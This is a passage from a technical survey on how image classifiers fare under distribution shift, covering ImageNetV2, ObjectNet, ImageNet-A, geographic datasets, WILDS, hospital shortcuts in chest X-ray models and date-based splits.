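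| Version | Pictures chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Ten with the same spread of selection frequencies as the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Ten with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

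MatchedFrequency is closest to the original and is what people usually mean by ImageNetV2. On this version, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012.

Bad luck in drawing 10,000 pictures could not explain this, since it would move a score by only about one point. Excessive tuning to the old pictures was also an unlikely cause. It would have let newer models gain on the old test set without gaining as much on the new one. But the fitted line was

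acc_new = 1.11 · acc_old − 20.2%,

so each point gained on the old pictures went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. (Tuning that cost every model the same amount would leave this pattern intact, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.) They concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. Their three versions support this, because changing only the selection rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the whole spread among the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet that they tested.

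They also showed how harder pictures could produce such a regular pattern. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies on two test sets then puts all the classifiers on a straight line. Suppose the two sets have the same spread of difficulty and the new one is harder by 0.35 on the transformed scale. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old set gets 69% on the new one, and a classifier with 90% gets 82%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, although nothing in this scheme represents a shortcut. Recht and colleagues offer the scheme as an illustration and don't claim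 it is the true explanation.

#### A bias in the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies that could explain why the new pictures were harder than the old ones. Only about ten workers rated each picture, so its measured selection frequency was a rough estimate.

They compare the problem to sorting trick coins, which always land heads, from fair ones. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair coins will also land heads every time, and only more flips would tell them apart from the trick coins. Similarly, many Flickr search results are poor examples of their class, so a Flickr picture with a measured frequency of 0.75 probably scored that high by chance, and its true value is lower. An ImageNet picture with the same measurement comes from a set that people had already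 filtered for quality, so its true value is probably higher.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues work out the true selection frequencies that such matching would give the new test set:

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr.

Here n is the number of workers per picture, p_ImageNet and p_Flickr are the distributions of true selection frequency in the two sources, and α and β set the shape of the Flickr distribution. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values in one of their illustrations, 71% of the new set follows the ImageNet distribution and 29% follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution. The Flickr share shrinks as more workers rate each picture but never reaches zero.

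Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each picture to measure the actual effect. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 photographs, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new workers had to pass a quality screen, which may explain why both figures rose, but the original photographs also now had the higher average. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how large the accuracy gap would be if the true selection frequencies matched.

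| Estimate | Gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| As first measured | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighted using the 40 new ratings | 5.7 points |
| With a standard correction for the remaining noise, the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| With a fitted statistical model of the noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, the bias accounts for about 8 of the original 12 points. The first team's own ratings also suggest this bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those ratings per picture instead of the original ten, the gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the ratings was lowering accuracy.

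Three of ImageNetV2's four creators also worked on the study by Taori and colleagues, which kept ImageNetV2 as a main test. Similar human accuracy on the two sets suggests a model could do equally well on both, but it doesn't rebut the statistical argument, because a careful labeler may recognize a picture that hurried crowd workers pass over.

#### Pictures with several right answers

A later explanation is that the standard score accepts only one label per picture, though a photograph of a desk may show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a phone, all of them ImageNet classes. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. With one accepted label, the networks scored roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted, they scored 0 to 11 points lower,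 and 78 networks lost less than one point. The researchers attribute much of the original gap to crowded pictures, since they found several valid labels for about 48% of the ImageNetV2 pictures and only 16% of the ImageNet ones.

However, the two percentages come from different labeling projects, and the labelers may not have been equally thorough. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the ImageNet test set from scratch and found several valid labels for 33.3% of the pictures, twice the earlier figure. An older study of 1,000 pictures from each set found shares of 30.0% and 34.4%, which are much closer together. If ImageNetV2's labelers were simply more generous, the gap shrinks because the new scoring accepts more answers there than on ImageNet.

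Anzaku and colleagues also report a gap of only 0 to 6 points on a measure that compares all the labels a model predicts with the correct set. That gap is hard to interpret because the scores don't fit the printed formula, which counts the hundreds of absent classes as correct answers. The formula would put almost any network above 98%, but the best networks scored about 67% to 75% on one of the tests.

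ImageNetV2 is a weak test for shortcuts, whichever correction one accepts. It matches ImageNet's source, period, classes and procedure as closely as possible, so it does not deliberately vary any suspected cue. The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found does not rule out shortcuts. Workers might overlook a goldfish in an unusual setting, and a classifier that relies on the usual setting would fail on the same picture. With the correction, that failure would be attributed to selection frequency even though a shortcut caused it.

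### Staging the photographs

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) decided in advance what should vary between photographs, then paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app gave each worker the name of an object, usually without a picture, to avoid suggesting a typical example. The instructions specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. A box on the screen showed how to turn the object. A worker might have to lay a chair on its back in a washroom and photograph it from above.

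The researchers received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. They discarded many because workers who didn't own the object had photographed one on a screen. Random assignment weakens the usual links between an object and its surroundings, so a classifier can rely less on chairs standing upright in living rooms. Some links remain, because some objects are hard to balance in odd positions and some are more likely to appear in a person's hand. The objects also had to be safe, movable and of moderate size.

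ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Seven people asked to name the objects in each scene got about 95% right.

Barbu and colleagues tried to show that the three controls caused the drop. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by a network's performance, then averaged the rankings across classes. They did the same for rotation and camera angle. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. They argue that these gaps would be close to zero if the controls did not affect the network, and that using only the favorable conditions mostly restores ordinary accuracy.

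The ranking step exaggerates the gaps, because the best of four rooms will look better than the worst even if the room makes no difference. The shared classes have about 164 pictures each, or about 41 per room. ResNet-152, a widely used network, had an overall accuracy of 29%. If a network's true accuracy were 29% in every class and room, its best and worst rooms would still differ by about 15 points on average by chance. Real classes differ in difficulty, which makes that figure somewhat lower, but much of the reported gap for backgrounds could still be noise. A better analysis would compare rooms chosen beforehand, such as chairs in living rooms against chairs in washrooms, or use half of the pictures to choose the best and worst rooms and the other half to measure the gap.

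A second argument comes from an experiment in which Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. The gain on ObjectNet was much smaller, so the network had more to overcome than a new style of photograph that it could learn quickly. Varied positions and backgrounds would explain this, but so would cluttered scenes or wrong labels.

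#### Cropping and labels

In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Ali Borji objected that ImageNet photographs often show a single object in close-up, while ObjectNet photographs often show several objects. A network could therefore be marked wrong for naming the table in a picture labeled "teapot". Borji drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the classes shared with ImageNet, then tested networks on the boxed part alone. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points in his own tests. But his networks had done worse on the whole pictures than those of Barbu and colleagues, so accuracy on the boxed parts was only 10 to 15 points above the published scores.

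That leaves roughly 25 to 35 of the original 40 to 45 points. Borji calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would have remained even if cropping had added 30 points to the best published scores. His later paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), also concludes that the networks still do much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

He also found wrong labels, including on pictures labeled as a pillow and a skirt, and objects that people could hardly recognize. He noticed these while drawing boxes, so they don't establish how common such pictures are. Volkov and colleagues have since estimated that at least 436 of the 18,574 pictures, or 2.3%, have wrong labels. Even three times as many wrong labels would account for only about 7 points of the drop.

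Cropping a picture removes the background, but it also removes competing objects and makes the labeled one larger. Any of these changes could explain why accuracy for bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet pictures to the largest labeled object, accuracy fell, for example from 91.43% to 80.64% for a network called EVA-02. Surroundings seem to help on ImageNet and hurt on ObjectNet, as one would expect if classifiers depend on familiar contexts. But the comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks. Part of the loss on ImageNet also comes from stricter scoring, because a whole picture can have several accepted labels.

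ObjectNet is much better suited to finding shortcuts than ImageNetV2, because each picture is labelled with the room, camera angle and object rotation the worker was asked to use. A tester can compare a classifier's accuracy on chairs in one type of room with its accuracy on chairs in another. But workers photographed different chairs in different homes, so the comparison needs many pictures to average out the other differences.

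### Keeping what a model gets wrong

Both of those test sets include pictures that are easy for a classifier. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed such pictures when they built ImageNet-A, which they describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that a model can classify many easy pictures correctly using a spurious cue, and that these pictures make models look better than they are.

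For the paper "Natural Adversarial Examples," researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes that a good classifier shouldn't confuse and downloaded pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and a search engine. They ran ten crops of each picture through two versions of the network ResNet-50. If either version classified any crop correctly, or gave the right class a probability above 15%, they discarded the picture. They also kept at most 15 pictures of each kind of mistake, such as Persian cats labeled as lynxes. Finally, they picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 pictures downloaded for the dragonfly class, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 in the finished set, which has 7,500 pictures across all classes.

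The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of these pictures correctly. DenseNet-121, a network with a different design that was not used to filter the pictures, classified about 2% correctly, roughly 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes. The pictures therefore exposed weaknesses that the two designs shared. Training on ten times as much data raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

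Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described mistakes that look like shortcuts, in which classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These explanations are plausible, but nobody removed the feeder from a picture to see whether the answer changed. Because the pictures were selected, they also can't be used to estimate how often such cues mislead a classifier in ordinary use. For dragonflies, the filter removed 89% of the pictures, and people chose the final 80 from the rest.

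The images in ImageNet-A therefore differ from those in ImageNet in whatever ways happened to make ResNet-50 misclassify them. Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found that the line rose sharply beyond ResNet-50's level. They call this bend a "knee".

Recht and colleagues' scheme of skill and difficulty may explain the bend. The filter removes the pictures that ResNet-50 can recognize, and weaker models mostly fail on the rest too. But many of the remaining pictures are probably only slightly too hard for ResNet-50, so a slightly better model recognizes many of them. ResNet-50 may have misclassified others because of some peculiarity of its training that later models don't share. In both cases, the test soon becomes easier for newer models because its difficulty is tied to one model. Researchers could filter again with a newer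 model, but graduate students spent several months on the original selection, and scores on the new set would not be comparable with the old ones.

Video-frame tests also select for errors, but separately for each model, by scoring it on its worst answer among neighboring frames. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier labeled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames of one video. Because the object and the background hardly change between frames, such tests can show that a model's answers are fragile, but they are poor at exposing reliance on the background.

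Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers on two datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million extra pictures, scored 2.4 and 7.4 points above the usual trend on them, respectively. Among the models with extra training data, it was the only one that had both high accuracy and a substantial gain over the trend.

### Photographing neglected places

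People choose which pictures to share on Flickr, and Barbu and colleagues point out that this favors some objects, backgrounds and lighting conditions over others. It also favors some countries.

Dollar Street, a project of the Swedish foundation Gapminder, is a collection of photographs of the same categories of household objects in homes around the world, labeled with each household's country and income. DeVries, Misra and colleagues used it in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) to test commercial recognition services. The services did worse on objects from poorer households, and their accuracy was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso.

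Either a shortcut or unfamiliar objects could produce such a gap, and DeVries and colleagues found signs of both when they looked at the mistakes. Dish soap may be a bar in one home and a bottle in another, and a classifier trained only on bottles has no examples of bars. Toothbrushes look much alike everywhere, but not every household keeps them in a bathroom. A classifier that recognizes a toothbrush only beside a sink is relying on the setting, which is a shortcut. Inspecting mistakes can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

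Labels are another possible cause. Whether an open fire with a pot over it counts as a "stove" depends on the labeler, and people in different places may use the word differently. Volkov and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet. All their labelers had a European background, and they had to study classes such as "abaya", a loose robe worn by some Muslim women, online.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues introduced GeoDE in 2023, with 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of objects from six world regions. They asked people in each region to photograph particular objects, so the collection depends less on what people like to post online. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested nearly 100 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023). Accuracy differed by 7 to 20 points between regions, even for models trained on huge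 sets of captioned web pictures. Models that did better on ImageNet often had larger regional gaps. These results predate 2025, so they don't establish how large the gaps are for current models.

A researcher could separate the causes by combining this approach with ObjectNet's, having people in each region photograph the same local object in several rooms. If accuracy changed with the room, the setting would be the likely cause. If accuracy stayed low in every room, then probably either the classifier could not recognize that form of the object or the label was disputed.

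### How newer models score

The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has shrunk as models have improved. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) lists 90.94% on ImageNet and 84.22% on ImageNetV2 for Model Soups ViT-G, a large network made by averaging the weights of several trained versions. The network lost 6.7 points, compared with 11 to 14 for the 2019 models, and it scored higher on the new pictures than any of those models did on the old ones. Its ImageNetV2 score is also about 3.5 points above the 80.7% predicted by extending the line fitted to the 2019 models, though this comparison is rough because those models had at most 83% accuracy.

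Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026, and SigLIP2-g, a model trained to match pictures with text, on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. They counted how often the two models gave the same answer and how often that answer differed from the official label. These counts give a minimum accuracy for each model, because both are right whenever their shared answer matches the label.

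| Test set | Pictures | Both models gave the same answer | That answer differed from the label | Implied minimum accuracy of each model | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 60% | 436 |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 58% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 40% | 433 |

The true accuracies are probably higher, since one model may be right where the other is wrong. Even the minimum on ObjectNet is twice the 29% that ResNet-152 scored, and the minimum on ImageNet-A is far above DenseNet-121's 2%. This doesn't establish that the newer models use fewer shortcuts, because they trained on far more pictures, perhaps including some of the test photographs. The makers of ObjectNet foresaw that risk and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that people could recognize copies in other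 datasets.

General-purpose models also have trouble with ImageNet's labeling conventions. GPT-5.4 scored 72.54% on ImageNet with the original labels, below the best specialized network of 2018, and 77.64% with the corrected labels. A low score can therefore reflect disputed labels as well as failures to recognize objects.

The last column of the table depends on an assumption about how often the two models agree on a wrong answer. On ImageNet pictures with corrected labels, they do so in about 2.6% of cases for the ImageNet-A classes. Volkov and colleagues assume the same rate on ImageNet-A and attribute the excess, up to 14.80%, to wrong labels. But ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because they mislead classifiers. If both models take a hummingbird feeder as a sign of a hummingbird, they will agree on "hummingbird" in a picture that has none, and the method will count a correct label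 as a mistake. A person has to look at the picture to tell whether the label or the models are wrong.

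## Splitting data by hospital, camera, place and time

Collecting new test photographs can take months, and for some tasks, such as finding tumors, researchers can't pay strangers to take them. But hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellites have already produced large archives, often with a record of where and when each image was taken. Researchers can use these archives to test a model under a realistic shift by tagging each image with its domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from, and choosing which domains the model may train on.

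### How the weights define the shift

Koh and colleagues treat the training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of domains:

P_train = Σ q_d^train · P_d

P_test = Σ q_d^test · P_d

As before, P_d is the distribution of domain d, and the weight q_d is its share of the data. Each P_d stays fixed, so only the weights change between training and test. In domain generalization, all test domains have zero weight in training. In subpopulation shift, all test domains appear in training, but in different proportions.

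A trained model's accuracy on a mixture of domains is the weighted average of its accuracies on each domain, Σ q_d^test · acc_d. Suppose that 90% of the data come from a city hospital, where a model is right 94% of the time, and 10% from a rural hospital, where it is right 74% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 92%. If the two hospitals contributed equally, it would be 84%, and no mixture of the two could bring it below 74%. Worst-group accuracy therefore suits subpopulation shift, because it is the lowest accuracy that any change in proportions can produce. It does not limit how low the model's accuracy could be at a third hospital. For domain generalization, researchers therefore hold out whole domains and usually report the average score on them.

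As with the hospitals and the comment filter discussed earlier, the choice between the two depends on what will change once the model is in use, and some applications face both. The formula assumes that each domain's distribution stays the same. If a hospital replaces its scanners, its old and new images have different distributions and should count as two domains.

### Tissue slides, cells and camera traps

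WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, includes six image datasets split in these ways. All the models in the table had standard training. The researchers chose the training settings using validation data. For the first three datasets, this data came from domains or years that were in neither the training set nor the test set.

| Dataset | Task | What is new in the test | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
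|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Name the animal | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Classify buildings and land use from satellite images | Years | Worst-region accuracy | 57.4% | 32.8% |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
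| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |

For the last three datasets, the in-distribution score comes from a model that had also trained on some data from the test domains.

Camelyon17 has 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut them into about 450,000 small patches, and the task is to predict whether the center of a patch contains tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Much of the difference between hospitals comes from the dyes that make the tissue visible under a microscope. On a similar dataset, other researchers closed the accuracy gap by varying the colors of the training images. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy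 on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so that hospital's patches were not simply harder than those from other hospitals.

Koh and colleagues selected equal numbers of tumor and normal patches from each hospital, so a model that recognized only the hospital would do no better than chance. The model could still have learned a rule about color that works with three hospitals' dyes but fails with another's. It may also have learned to recognize individual slides, since slides with large tumors contribute more tumor patches. Recognizing slides could have raised the 93.2% score, which was measured on patches from the same slides as the training data, but it would not help at a new hospital.

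RxRx1 also separates the domain from the label. Its microscope images come from 51 laboratory batches, and each batch contains nearly all of the 1,139 treatments, so knowing the batch gives almost no clue to the treatment. Accuracy still fell by 9.9 points in new batches. Small differences in how technicians run an experiment can alter the features a model should use, so accuracy can drop in a new domain even if the model doesn't rely on a shortcut based on the domain.

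With camera traps, the place does give clues to the label, because each camera repeatedly photographs the same background and the same local animals. iWildCam contains 203,029 images from 323 cameras, with 182 possible labels, including "empty". Koh and colleagues trained on 243 of the cameras, used 32 for validation and tested on 48. Cameras take pictures in bursts, so they kept each burst on one side of the split to prevent nearly identical pictures from appearing in both training and test data. They measured in-distribution performance on pictures that the training cameras took on other days.

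The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where P, the precision, is the share of pictures given that label that really show the species, and R, the recall, is the share of the species' pictures that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over species, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with thousands. At new cameras, macro F1 fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The model probably lost most on the less common animals, though macro F1 also depends on which species are in the test set. Koh and colleagues suspect that the model learned to expect certain species in certain places, which would be a shortcut. That would fit the earlier camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, in which cropping out the background shrank the gap, but nobody repeated that check for this model.

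### When region and year change together

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) combines the two kinds of shift. Each of its domains is one region in one year. The model trains on satellite images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onward. Its score is its accuracy in the worst of five regions. Regional results from a separate set of runs, which differ slightly from the scores above, show where accuracy fell.

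| Region | Accuracy, before 2013 | Accuracy, 2016 onward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 points |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 points |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 points |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 points |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 points |

On images from the training period, Africa was one of the two best regions, so comparing regions within that period would have revealed no problem there. Comparing average accuracy across periods would have shown a moderate drop, from 59.7% to 53.0%. The large gap appears only for images from Africa in later years. The training set had none of these, though it included images from Africa and images from earlier years.

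A shortage of African training images can't fully explain the drop in accuracy there, because Oceania also had few and did much better. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period, and that places in Oceania may look more like the regions with plenty of data. African images also show far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from other regions, but if that was already true before 2013, it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell only afterwards. A new satellite sensor came into service in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping when it arrived.

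In another experiment, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018. Worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy from 53.0% to 57.4%. Much of the loss therefore came from the lack of recent training data. A model may fail on new kinds of buildings because it has never seen them, so the loss alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

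### Hospitals that give away the diagnosis

Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumor and normal patches by design. In ordinary medical records, some hospitals have many more cases of a disease than others, which makes the hospital a clue to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

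AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The 0.931 was suspicious because the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. The combined score can exceed both only if the model does especially well at comparing a patient from one hospital with a patient from the other. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, scored 0.861. This rule would not help a doctor whose patients are all at the same hospital.

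To use this rule, a model has to recognize the hospital from the X-ray. A second network, trained to identify the source, was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 95.59% of Indiana X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place to mark the patient's left or right side. Hiding the token would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

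The hospital's identity was therefore available to the pneumonia model, but this doesn't prove that the model used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five new datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Exactly 5% of the patients in every dataset had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
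|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it trained on. The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at those hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the model that scored 0.641.

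The original model, trained on both hospitals, dropped from 0.931 on internal data to 0.815 in Indiana. Models trained on only one hospital had smaller drops but scored lower in Indiana, 0.725 for the NIH model and 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model. Training on both hospitals therefore mostly inflated the internal score and didn't make the model worse elsewhere. The patients also differed, since the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai ones came from people too ill to go to the radiology department.

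### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an X-ray's source often predicted its diagnosis perfectly, because researchers had few X-rays of infected patients and took their healthy comparisons from older collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and their negative ones from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Any visible difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. In terms of the mixture formula, each training domain contained only one label, so a model could not learn from the data to distinguish signs of the disease from signs of the source.

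The networks did very well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size did not explain it. The meaning of the label might also have changed. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when a patient's lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

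Next, they looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, sometimes marked the lungs. They also marked the letters that indicate left or right, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to diagnose COVID-19. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed the letters and altered the edges of the image.

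The most direct evidence came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. A drop of 5.63 divides the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size hardly ever had such a large effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the odds. These edits didn't change the lungs, so the lungs can't explain the changed predictions. But the main reported swap involved only one pair of images, so it doesn't establish how often the markers decided the outcome.

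DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on data from a single region, Valencia, but these did just as badly on the first dataset. The positive and negative X-rays still came from separate collections, one from several hospitals and the other from a single hospital in different years. Some cues, such as the patient's position, carried over between the two datasets, so testing at a second hospital can miss them. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, at least one of the published detectors had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

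Researchers can look for such cues before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can tell COVID-19 images from the rest, its property is linked to the label. Sharpness and contrast were both linked to the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was linked to it in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Finding no link for the tested properties would not rule out a link with others, such as side markers.

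A model can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut, which may affect some groups more than others. AI can infer demographic data from chest X-rays, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether models that use this information make less fair predictions, both on data like their training data and on outside data. The study covers X-rays, skin images and eye images, and includes six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Testing on outside data matters because a model that treats patient groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another, just as the gap between regions in FMoW was small until a second condition changed.

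Tests across hospitals are still far from routine. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, found that most studies of AI for kidney imaging train and test on data from one hospital. In one study that compared scanners, an MRI model did worse on scanners not made by GE. A reporting guideline from the same year, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, recommends that authors discuss scanners, clinical settings and patient groups missing from training.

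### Splitting by date

Every deployed model runs on data collected after its training data, so a split by date is realistic for almost any application. The researcher trains on all the data from before a cutoff date and tests on later data.

*Wild-Time* (2022) is a benchmark of splits by time, with six tasks from five datasets in areas that include news, healthcare and facial recognition. Performance fell substantially on all six tasks. Time doesn't always have such a large effect, though. The Amazon and Yelp reviews that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS changed little over several years.

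A drop in performance over time is also hard to explain, because many things may have changed in the meantime. Koh and colleagues mention a medical model that got worse when a hospital changed its electronic record system, which abruptly changed how staff entered data. The satellite images changed more gradually. Average accuracy was 53.0% on all images from 2016 onward, but 48.1% on those from 2017, the last year in the data. Comparing scores year by year can at least distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

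Dates and other domain tags might also help during training, by indicating which patterns hold in every domain and which hold in only some. So far the benefit has been small. *Wild-Time* compared 13 methods, and none was consistently more robust than standard training. Koh and colleagues tried three methods that use domain tags. CORAL pushes the network to represent different domains in statistically similar ways, IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain, and Group DRO minimizes the error on the worst domain. On the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, they scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% respectively, while standard training scored 70.3%. On iWildCam, CORAL had a slightly higher macro F1 than standard training (32.8 against 31.0), and the other two did worse.

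### Splitting by a computed characteristic

*ControlledShifts* uses two functions to describe how data is split in general. The function c assigns each example a description, and f uses that description to place the example in the training or test set. For Camelyon17, c would return the hospital, and f would hold out the fifth hospital. A split can also use a property that nobody recorded, because c can be a program that measures something in the data.

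*ControlledShifts* splits about 45,000 driving scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, in three ways to test models that predict where road users will go next. The first split holds out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, which human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behavior. *ControlledShifts* then removes these road users from the test scenes, so this shift is partly synthetic. The second split holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, where other road users are more likely to cross the car's path. For the third, a program converts each map into a network of connected roads, groups similar networks and holds out the most distinctive groups.

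The table shows how error changes from familiar scenes to test scenes. Position error is the distance between a road user's true final position and the nearest of six predictions. A collision is a predicted path that came within 25 centimeters of another road user's actual path. The naive predictor has neither a map nor information about other road users.

| Test scenes | Position error, naive predictor | Position error, four full models | Collision rate, average of all five |
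|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1% | −1% to +1% | 0% |
| Many background road users, then removed | +12% | +21% to +27% | −22% |
| High safety relevance | +3% | +8% to +21% | +26% |
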